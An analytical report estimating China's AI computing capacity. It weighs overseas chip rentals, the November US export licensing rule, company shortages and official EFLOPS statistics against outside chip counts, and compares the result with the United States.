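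Chinese companies act as if training models overseas works. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Moonshot looked for chips in Europe mainly to run its models, but also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

A reader replied under ChinaTalk's article that the bigger barrier is probably Chinese regulation, which restricts sending Chinese users' data abroad. This is more convincing, but it applies to only some of what firms do with chips abroad. Pre-training relies heavily on public text, which is much easier to move abroad than customer records. The rules would hinder a company that wanted to improve a model with conversations from its Chinese users, or to answer those users from a server in Malaysia. They matter less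 for serving customers outside China.

A Chinese developer could sensibly pre-train a model in Johor and then run it in China for users there. Chips rented abroad and chips inside China are not fully interchangeable, mostly for legal reasons.

### What the November rule may reveal

The licensing rule of 19 November should give American officials some of the missing records. It applies to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s, equivalent to only about 300 Blackwell chips, or 38 servers. Tencent's deal is about 50 times that threshold.

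The threshold also applies to the combined total of "linked" data centres, which are sites networked to share work as one system. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner can't import chips for a local customer and then freely hand them to a Chinese one.

Three kinds of record should come out of this:

- **Licence applications.** An application will presumably have to describe the customer and the amount of computing power. There is a precedent in the January rule on H200s, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list remote users whose parent company is Chinese.
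- **Ownership checks.** Data centres and exporters have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This should make it harder to hide behind a local company.
- **Monthly reports.** American-owned buyers are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries only if somebody reports the shipments every month (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The reports should give officials a running count of new American-owned chips in those countries, even if they don't name the tenants.

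Oracle, which has a site in Johor, can use the exemption for shipments to Malaysia because it is an American company. It would still need a licence to send more chips to a site that provides ByteDance with computing power above the threshold.

The records will have gaps. An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese use, which in US export law includes having good reason to know. The rule also doesn't cover small rentals, though 700 H100s, just below the threshold, could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in a little over five months. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt too, so ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could have a lot of chips abroad that never appear in an application.

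Another gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, so outside researchers may learn only what officials or Congress choose to release.

The rule may also shrink the market before anyone has measured it. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. Earlier in November, Nvidia had already set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business (Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Nvidia would have little reason to set that quota unless some partners were renting mostly to Chinese firms.

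If operators sell the chips, they could go to other tenants, or smugglers could move some to China. Either way, ChinaTalk's and King's figures from the spring would be out of date.

### What Moonshot could lose

Moonshot reacted by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the same week the US announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price Tencent agreed to pay, $150 million would rent about 1,900 B200s, or 4,700 H100e. Those chips could repeat the estimated pre-training run for Kimi K3 in about five months, so the deal was significant for Moonshot even though it hardly affects the national total.

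The company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A doubling would make sense if rented chips abroad supplied about half of Moonshot's computing power and nothing else limited its pace, but both assumptions are uncertain. Moonshot might find other chips at home or use less computing power on each model. A company that wants Washington to relax the rule also has a reason to make the damage sound serious. Still, abandoning a $150 million contract is better evidence than an anonymous forecast, and it suggests that Moonshot at least takes the rule seriously.

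## Shortages and workloads as evidence of scarcity

Moonshot and other Chinese companies seem to need more chips. Several have raised prices, turned customers away or warned that a model would be late. These shortages may not mean that China as a whole has little computing power.

A company can run short of computing whether it has 5,000 chips or a million, because a shortage only means that customers or engineers want more than it can supply at that moment. Apparent signs of a shortage can also have causes other than a small stock of chips. Demand may have jumped overnight, or the company may want higher margins, have run out of money, or own plenty of chips of the wrong kind.

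### DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Republic World's *China’s DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut*. DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year.

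DeepSeek's list price for a million output tokens is $3.48 on Pro and $0.28 on Flash (Quartz, 2026). Model size doesn't explain a gap that big, because Pro needs only a little under four times as much arithmetic per token as Flash, judging by their active parameters. DeepSeek apparently wanted most customers to use the smaller model.

Within days, DeepSeek offered a 75% discount on Pro, and in May it made the discount permanent. Pro then cost about three times as much as Flash, close to the difference in how much arithmetic the two models require. A company with no spare chips has little reason to attract customers by cutting prices. New hardware may have arrived, as the leaked transcript of Liang's investor meeting suggests, or too few people may have been willing to pay the launch price. According to Digital Pakistan, DeepSeek didn't confirm whether a better supply of Ascends was the reason.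 The April price is therefore poor evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had a month later.

Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% in February because the number of users was growing so fast (Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). Two analysts at a Chinese brokerage, 李 and 刘 (2026), in *算力供给、需求迎关键信号*, say that Zhipu raised the prices for its model-access service by 83% in the first quarter and still couldn't meet demand. They also say that the service's annualised revenue had grown about 60-fold in a year. If prices rose by 83%, the amount of use must have grown roughly 33-fold:

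60 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 33

So Zhipu was short of computing power even though it was supplying far more than a year earlier. It had also just listed its shares, which gave it a reason to show investors that customers would pay more.

Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026 because requests in the 48 hours after Kimi K3's launch had brought its chips close to their limit, according to TechNode (2026). It promised to reopen sales gradually as it added capacity, and subscriptions were on sale again by October, according to Sacra. The pause mainly shows that Moonshot underestimated how popular the model would be.

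Moonshot's plans for its next model are better evidence of scarcity. Early in the year, the company's president, Yutong Zhang, said it "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026), which could have meant it lacked money or chips. By the time Moonshot was planning Kimi K4, money was no longer the obstacle. The company needed more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train the model, but US rules stood in the way, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

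### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Tencent is not short of money. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times the figure for a year earlier. Yet its president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that supply restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power it could rent or build overseas, and that its next model might take longer as a result (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026)). Lau said Chinese chips were good enough for inference.

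Lau's comment is about the clearest statement of scarcity any Chinese company has made. A late model can have many causes, and a chip shortage is less embarrassing to admit than a failed training run. But Lau was describing a problem that Tencent couldn't solve with money, just as Washington was tightening the rules on renting computing power overseas.

Alibaba gave a similar warning a day later. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba's cloud revenue had grown by 53% in the latest quarter, but that chief executive Eddie Wu expected growth of only 30% to 45% in the next financial year, partly because of the new export rules. Wu also said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for data-centre construction.

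Money may be part of Alibaba's problem. It spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it brought in that quarter, although it had raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August. Its capital spending rose 60%, but Alibaba attributed this partly to higher component prices and increased purchases of ordinary processors, so analysts can't assume it bought 60% more AI chips. Tencent's capital spending is also hard to convert into a number of chips, because much of it was prepayment for equipment.

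Wu also said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips and expected them to handle the largest training runs by early 2027 (Yicai Global, *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, 2026). Alibaba has an interest in praising its own chips, but if Wu is right, this would be a real change, because Chinese developers have usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference (王, *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, 2026). Alibaba plans to reserve T-Head's best chips mainly for training and buy other Chinese chips for inference. Both companies lack chips good enough to train their best models.

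### American companies run short too

A company can run short of computing power even in a country with many chips, as OpenAI has in the United States. Like Moonshot, OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions after a surge in use, pausing ChatGPT Plus sales for about a month in November 2023. In March 2025 it limited image generation because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, "our GPUs are melting". PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quotes a similar line from Moonshot's announcement, "our GPUs are feeling it".

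Prices have risen in both China and the United States. The cost of renting an H100 for a year rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by 李 and 刘. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies raised their prices for access to models by as much as 463%. Amazon and Microsoft did so despite having some of the largest computing fleets in the world.

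Outsiders therefore can't tell from rationing whether a country has few chips or has many but even greater demand. The law stops Chinese companies, but not American ones, from buying the best chips even when they have the money. The statements from Tencent and Moonshot are useful because they mention that restriction, but they don't include the number of chips either company has.

### Why some data centres are idle

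AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites a March 2025 MIT Technology Review report that many newly built data centres in China were sitting empty. Companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150 of them, according to TechSpot. TechRadar says as much as 80% of the new capacity was reportedly unused. At the same time, DeepSeek was complaining of limited computing power.

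Both reports can be true, because computing power in one place can't always replace computing power in another. The type of chip matters most. Training a leading model takes thousands of fast, identical chips in one place, with very fast connections between them. A hundred data centres with 1,000 assorted chips each would add 100,000 chips to a national count, but they wouldn't help Moonshot train Kimi K4.

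Software makes shortages worse. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, says that moving a model from one company's chips to another's can mean rewriting a lot of code. It also says that China's computing power is scattered among many owners and regions, which makes it hard to match to customers. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, describes temporary shortages alongside computing power that sits idle for long periods.

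Location, the usual explanation for underused data centres in western China, is only partly convincing. Local governments built data centres there for the cheap electricity, but some run at only 20% to 30% of capacity, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian think tank. One reason the article gives is the delay in sending data to users in the east. But a signal takes only about 15 milliseconds to travel from Guiyang, the capital of the western province of Guizhou, to Shanghai and back, which could matter for a video game but hardly for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The article's other reasons are more plausible: too few fibre connections, high charges for sending data, and a lack of skilled staff and local customers.

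Reports that a data centre is running at 20% of capacity often don't specify whether the figure refers to racks or chips. If it refers to racks, the centre may not contain many idle chips, because most of the unused space could be empty, like the quarter of the racks at Horinger New Area that reportedly aren't in use. If it refers to chips, the ones nobody is renting still count towards China's stock, even though they do little for its laboratories.

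The 2025 reports may be out of date too. According to official figures quoted by CAICT, China's use of AI models rose from 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Some of the data centres that stood empty in early 2025 have probably found customers since.

### Counting the work instead of the chips

To avoid the problems with individual cases, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing all of China's AI work requires. It also estimated the number of chips, at about 2.7 million H100e.

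Its analyst estimated that inference would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business use of AI models through cloud services accounts for the largest part, about 50,000, and recommendation systems for shopping and video apps account for 30,000. The analyst is least confident in the estimate of 45,000 for surveillance, military work and industrial systems combined.

Chips used for inference aren't busy all the time, because demand falls at night and companies need spare capacity for sudden peaks. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time:

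237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, ChinaTalk started with the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and multiplied them by 1.5, because it suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their computing. It then estimated how much training all the other laboratories do, and arrived at 298 million H100e-hours a year. It assumes that training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours:

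298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk treats as the minimum China needs. The last step allows for chips that are in transit, newly installed, in reserve or idle between training runs. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 1.5-fold increase for underreporting is a guess about motives, since nobody has found missing hours. Underreporting on that scale is possible, because V3's published details don't rule out even twice the reported hours. But the increase has little effect on the final total, which would fall only to about 2.6 million without it, even if it had inflated every training estimate by half.

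### How much the 20% matters

The assumption about the whole fleet matters much more. ChinaTalk puts it at 10% to 30%, based on conversations and other people's estimates. Changing only this assumption from 10% to 30% lowers the result from 5.6 million to 1.9 million.

There is also a problem with the division itself. The 558,000 H100e already include inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months a year. If 20% is the share of all chips doing something at a given moment, ChinaTalk should divide the number of *busy* chips by it. There are 237,000 of those for inference, and 298 million hours of training a year is equivalent to about 34,000 chips running continuously. The total is 271,000 H100e, and the results are about half as large:

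| Share of the fleet in use | Total using 558,000, as ChinaTalk did | Total using 271,000 busy chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

ChinaTalk's 20% figure is hard to believe even if it means the share of chips that are installed and available for work. Four-fifths of the fleet, or 2.2 million H100e, would then be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service while companies are turning customers away. It is also odd to assume that training chips sit idle for eight months a year when Tencent says a lack of them is delaying its next model.

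The amount of work is just as uncertain. To estimate business use, ChinaTalk assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the official count of 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100e, about 30 times ChinaTalk's figure for all inference. But the official count probably includes many tokens that need much less computing, such as answers from small models or text that a model only reads. A model the size of V4-Flash could process all 140 trillion on 237,000 H100e running at about 9% of their peak speed. The official count therefore doesn't prove ChinaTalk wrong, but it shows how heavily such estimates depend on the assumed number of tokens per chip.

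ChinaTalk says its two analysts didn't share their results until both had finished, which rules out deliberate matching. Even so, the 2.8 million figure is almost no evidence for the 2.7 million figure, because the demand estimate's range is wide enough to include a chip count of 2 million or 5 million. Correcting the double counting would also have reduced the demand estimate's central figure to half the chip count. ChinaTalk says both numbers could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

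Estimates based on workloads also miss the demand that companies couldn't meet, such as the customers Moonshot turned away in July. This makes the method particularly unreliable for forecasts. If inference grew fivefold in 2026, ChinaTalk's formula would give a fleet of about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 880,000 that year. Most of the growth in inference would have to come from getting more work out of each chip. Tencent says Chinese chips already produce far more tokens than it expected a year ago.

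## Adding up the national total

Estimates based on workloads are too loose to show how much computing power China has, so the better totals come from adding up chips. ChinaTalk published the most complete count in April 2026, with figures that mostly run to the end of 2025:

| Part | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
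| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. This is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, the range would be about 2.2 to 4 million.

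Some errors should cancel out. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in Malaysia serving Chinese customers, they would move from the smuggled row to the rented one and the total would stay the same. The wider range may still be safer to quote, since the separate ranges don't allow for a category of chips that the analyst missed.

### Rented chips and the gap with Epoch AI

Epoch AI says the 660,000 H100e it estimates were smuggled would be roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total is 40% higher, but it includes rented chips outside China, which Epoch AI doesn't count. Without them, ChinaTalk's total is 1.82 million.

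Another comparison in Epoch AI's report brings the two even closer. According to the report, the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself. Those two sources must then total about 1.2 million, and adding the smuggled chips gives almost 1.9 million.

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals are closer than the estimates that make them up, because the differences nearly cancel. ChinaTalk estimates about 160,000 H100e more in lawful and Chinese-made chips, while Epoch AI estimates about 210,000 H100e more in smuggled chips.

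The total should include rented chips if it measures the computing power Chinese companies can use to train models, but not if it measures what they would have left if Washington cut off all rentals. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) counts chips by owner, so it assigns the chips that ByteDance uses in Johor to Oracle. A world ranking by ownership therefore credits American companies with some computing power that Chinese companies use.

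### What China's official figures count

China's industry ministry publishes its own national total, which it calls "intelligent computing power". The unit is the EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the figure for June 2025 converts like this:

788 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 797,000 H100e

(H100e uses 8-bit speeds, but most AI chips are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the result is about the same.)

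| Date | Official figure, EFLOPS | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The September figure is the newest. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reported it from a government press conference. The other figures come from the ministry and its research institute. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the same December figure from the National Data Administration.

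The conversion depends on the figures being 16-bit, and Chinese sources say they are for two of the five dates. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, labels the June 2025 figure "FP16" (16-bit), and Xinhua (2026) does the same for June 2026. Xinhua also reports that computing power grew by 177% in a year, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185, so both figures belong to the same series. The notes to the ministry's five-year plan, which gives the December figure, don't mention precision.

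None of these sources specifies whether the speeds are "dense" or "sparse". Nvidia advertises twice the dense speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips weights that are zero. If Chinese data centres reported the sparse speed, every number in the right-hand column would need to be halved, and China would have had only 1.3 million H100e in September.

The figures almost certainly leave out chips abroad. CAICT's 2021 *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* covers only the mainland, without Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. If the ministry still uses that definition, its total also omits the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly in Hong Kong in November. It is less clear whether the total includes smuggled chips. A data centre could easily report its machines' speed without saying where it bought them.

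The official figure should therefore be compared with the 1.8 to 1.9 million H100e that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate are in China. For December 2025, the official figure is a little lower, at 1.6 million. Chips take some months to get from sale to use, and the official figure had reached 1.9 million by March 2026.

For a rough current total, add ChinaTalk's rented chips to the September figure:

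2.62 million + 1.03 million ≈ 3.6 million H100e

The rental estimate dates from before the November rule, so this may already be too high.

### Why the official growth rates are misleading

Some of the 146% year-on-year rise in the official figure for September probably comes from counting computing power that the ministry had previously missed. The official figure rose by about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025. Half of Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's output and for smuggling that year comes to only about 500,000, and the smaller Chinese chipmakers can't make up the difference. Some of the extra chips may have arrived earlier and taken months to install. But the ministry has also been building an automatic monitoring system for computing centres, according to Xinhua, and it announced in September that monitoring now covers the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's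 smart computing scale surges* (2026).

An earlier jump was certainly a change of method, so the figures before and after it don't form a trend. The ministry put AI computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, or 32% of all computing power, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Three months later its figure was 748 EFLOPS, but the share was still only 35%. If AI computing had grown eightfold while everything else stayed the same, its share would have jumped to about 80%. The market research firm IDC had put the 2024 total at 725 EFLOPS, as 谷 reported, which also suggests that 748 was the old quantity measured in a new way.

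Chinese agencies don't always agree either. In August the head of a state data institute put the national total at 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That is about 217,000 H100e more than the ministry's figure for the same date, a difference equal to nearly half the computing power China lawfully bought from Nvidia and AMD before the H200.

### The claim that China has 6,000 times more

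In April, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's March figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the total for China's machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. For the ratio to be 6,000, those machines must have totalled only about 0.3 EFLOPS.

The two numbers measure different things because the Top500 tests computers with 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the kind behind the ministry's figure. By the article's own estimate, the ministry's figure would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic. That alone cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between about 380 and 730.

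The rest of the gap exists because the Top500 is not a count of AI chips. Owners choose whether to enter their machines, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The list also leaves out most commercial data centres. The same method would wrongly suggest a vast hidden reserve in the United States, whose AI chips could perform roughly 14,000 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic at the end of 2025. That is almost 8,000 times the speed of El Capitan, the American supercomputer at the top of the list.

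The official figure is in line with estimates of China's AI chips. It converts to 1.90 million H100e, about 5% more than ChinaTalk's count of chips inside the country. If China had 6,000 times ChinaTalk's estimate, it would have hundreds of times as many AI chips as the whole world had bought.

### Which uncertainties matter most

The first, second, fourth and fifth rows below show the distance between the two ends of ChinaTalk's 90% intervals:

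| Source of doubt | H100e at stake |
|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,200,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 1,150,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong (late 2026 only) | 600,000 |
| Output and speed of Chinese chips | 540,000 |
| Lawful imports | 175,000 |
| A100s and A800s that no longer work | up to 100,000 |

With Epoch AI's interval for smuggling, which is 1.3 million wide, smuggling would move to the top.

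The order also depends on the direction of the error. Smuggling could raise the total by almost 900,000 H100e, more than any other part, because its range stretches far above the median, but it could lower the total by only about 260,000. An analyst who worries that China has much more computing power than people think should look at smuggling first, and one who suspects the total is too high should look at rentals and Huawei.

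Even a perfect count of the chips that Nvidia and AMD lawfully sold to China would reduce the combined width of the four ranges by less than a tenth.

The biggest doubt about the official statistics is whether the speeds are dense or sparse, because they aren't labelled as either. The difference amounts to 1.3 million H100e in September's figure, more than anything in the table.

### Why the estimates agree so well

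ChinaTalk's workload estimate and its count of chips both came to about 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk took as a good sign. But the workload estimate depends on a guess that 20% of the fleet is in use, and that guess is so uncertain that the estimate could match almost any count.

The two figures may not describe the same chips. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as a share of "every chip China has ever purchased". That definition excludes chips that Chinese companies rent, so the 2.8 million should be compared with the 1.8 million inside China, and those numbers don't match.

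ChinaTalk and Epoch AI reach similar totals because they use much of the same data. ChinaTalk took its numbers for lawful sales and for Huawei from Epoch AI, and both based their smuggling estimates on the CNAS study. If Epoch AI has overestimated Huawei's output, both totals are too high. Their agreement shows that they did the sums in similar ways, but it is not much evidence that the inputs are right.

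The official figures are the most useful check because the Chinese government can get information directly from data centres. They match the outside estimates if we assume they use dense speeds, but anyone who makes that assumption because of the match can't also count the match as confirmation. A better argument for dense speeds is that sparse speeds would imply only 0.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk counts about 0.9 million from Chinese-made chips alone, before any imports. That argument again relies on Epoch AI's Huawei numbers, though.

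### Broken chips and chips in storage

ChinaTalk doesn't deduct burnt-out chips, but this probably matters less than it sounds, because the oldest chips are also the weakest. If every A100 and A800 in China had stopped working, the total would fall by only about 100,000 H100e, or 3.5%. Failures among newer chips would lower the total more. If a quarter of the smuggled chips were broken and nobody could repair them, that would remove another 113,000 H100e.

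Chips in storage can't train anything today, but they could be running in a few months. A count based on sales includes them straight away, while a government count of working data centres should include them only after they are installed.

Xinhua reports that 71.4% of the rack space in China's computing facilities was occupied in June 2026. Empty racks contain no chips, so multiplying the 2,185 EFLOPS by 71.4% to account for them would be a mistake. The percentage also covers both ordinary and AI computing facilities.

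### A national total is not a cluster

Even with a perfect total, outsiders would know little about the largest model China could train, because scattered chips can't replace one large cluster. CAICT says pre-training a big model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, but a centre with about 100 PFLOPS (a tenth of an EFLOPS, or about 100 H100s) is enough to adapt a smaller one.

The biggest sites are small next to the total. China Mobile's cluster in Harbin, which CAICT described in late 2025 as the largest single cluster of any telecoms operator in the world, has 6.93 EFLOPS (about 7,000 H100e), which was less than 1% of the national figure. All of Shanghai had 100 EFLOPS in July 2025, slightly more than Epoch AI now estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus.

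By June 2026 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Their computing power depends on which chips they use, since 10,000 H20s provide the computing power of only 1,500 H100s, and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs that of about 7,700.

The same caution applies to the "100,000-card" Dawning 8000, which the Chinese company Sugon showed at a Shanghai conference in July. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first such cluster made in China. Its 100,000 chips would equal about 17,000 H100e if they performed like Hygon's, and about 77,000 if they performed like the 910C. A conference display also doesn't show that anyone is running all 100,000.

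Chinese operators are trying to get around this by linking separate sites. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres at more than 95% of the speed of a single cluster. China Mobile reached 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model split between centres. If those results hold at a larger scale, the national total will matter more. But linking a few well-matched sites is far easier than combining hundreds of small ones with different chips and software.

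### How far ahead the United States is

King cites Epoch AI data showing that the main American cloud companies had about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. The table below treats every chip that Chinese firms rent as American-owned and subtracts it from the American total. This deliberately understates the American total, because companies outside the United States own some of those chips.

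| ChinaTalk's estimate for China | China, H100e | United States, H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1.75 million | 15.4 million | 8.8 |
| Median | 2.84 million | 15.0 million | 5.3 |
| High end | 4.8 million | 14.2 million | 3.0 |

Other published comparisons are in a similar range. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of almost five to one. It also cites RAND, an American research institute, as putting the US advantage in high-performance clusters at up to tenfold. Epoch AI's later estimate, based on trade data, is 72% to 10%, or about seven to one, but it counts chips by location, so chips that China rents abroad aren't included in its share.

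The United States leads in every one of these estimates. Even if the American figure were a quarter too high and China were at the top of its range, the United States would still have had twice as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a single American site, Colossus 2, had 1.475 million H100e at the end of November, more than half of the official total for mainland China in September.

The ranges are too wide to support narrower claims about whether China has smuggled more computing power than it lawfully bought, or whether most of the chips in the country are Chinese. They also can't show whether the American lead is threefold or ninefold, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company trying to catch up.

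The lead has probably grown this year. China's official total rose by about a million H100e, or 63%, in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million over the full year, or about 17 million in nine months at a steady rate. China's increase equals about 6% of that, while its official total was about 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or 9.9 million H100e, which is less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

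## Who gains from a high or a low figure

Ranges this wide let people pick the number that suits them. Many of the inputs also come from companies and officials who gain if outsiders believe a particular figure.

### Chinese laboratories

A Chinese developer has reason to report little computing power, because a low figure makes its engineers look efficient and avoids questions about banned chips. Those questions could harm the company. American officials almost blacklisted DeepSeek this year, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Collins 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*).

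The same developer may want to emphasize a shortage of computing power when talking to investors, because it is asking them for money to buy chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang calls computing power China's biggest gap with the United States. He was talking to backers of a $7 billion funding round, and Fan and Li report that these backers included a state investment fund for AI. DeepSeek then sought at least 10 billion yuan more, partly to pay for extra computing capacity.

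The shortage was probably real, since Tencent, which had plenty of money, described a similar one in November. But DeepSeek made its 75% price cut permanent in the same month as the meeting, which is odd for a company badly short of chips.

Another reason to think the transcript is genuine is that Liang's rule of charging about six times the cost of computing fits the 545% profit margin that DeepSeek published in 2025 (Beliūnas, 2026, *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*). But a forger could also have read that figure, and even a genuine transcript would contain only Liang's own claims.

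Developers also have reasons to make their computing power look large. DeepSeek claimed to have tens of thousands of chips in its job advertisements, while its V3 report mentioned 2,048. Both figures could be true, because the report described one cluster.

### Huawei and local governments

Huawei wants customers to believe that it can replace Nvidia, and the Chinese government wants Washington to believe the same. When Huawei announced its chip plans in September 2025, an analyst quoted in The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025) called it "good timing for China to show strength and gain negotiating leverage". These motives don't make the plans false, and Huawei has since brought some of them forward.

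This autumn Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim rests on Huawei's own data and could hardly be more convenient, but it is almost certainly right if it refers to lawful sales. Nvidia sold next to nothing in China in the first half of 2026 and roughly 89,000 H200s' worth in the quarter to October, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends this year. (Outselling a competitor that two governments are keeping out of the market is not much of a test of quality.)

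Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand, which Peddie calls candid, also serves the company's interests, because a shortage makes its product look popular to customers and helps to justify a 60% price rise.

Local governments and developers gain from announcing large projects, and some of the announcements don't add up. A tender from June 2025, described by LexisNexis (2025), was for a 20,000-petaflop computing hub in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The plan listed more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming graphics cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's 910C. At the usual eight chips per server, the Huawei machines alone would provide about 27,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic:

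4,500 × 8 × 0.75 petaflops = 27,000 petaflops

Either those servers hold fewer chips or somebody got the total wrong. And in June 2025 nobody could lawfully sell an H200 to China.

The same source has a more believable case from Hubei province, though it was still only a plan. A company told regulators it would install 128 H200 servers for 307 million yuan, or about $44,000 per chip, which is close to what smuggled H100s have cost.

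### Nvidia

Nvidia gains if people think smuggling is rare and Huawei is strong. The first belief makes new restrictions on Nvidia's other customers look unnecessary, and the second makes existing restrictions look self-defeating.

In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). But smugglers use air freight, and Singapore was already investigating Nvidia shipments when Huang spoke.

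Later events have made the denial less credible. Bloomberg published another version of it on 20 November 2025, the same day the Justice Department announced arrests over chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Both appear in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Supermicro charges followed in March, and one of the three defendants has now pleaded guilty.

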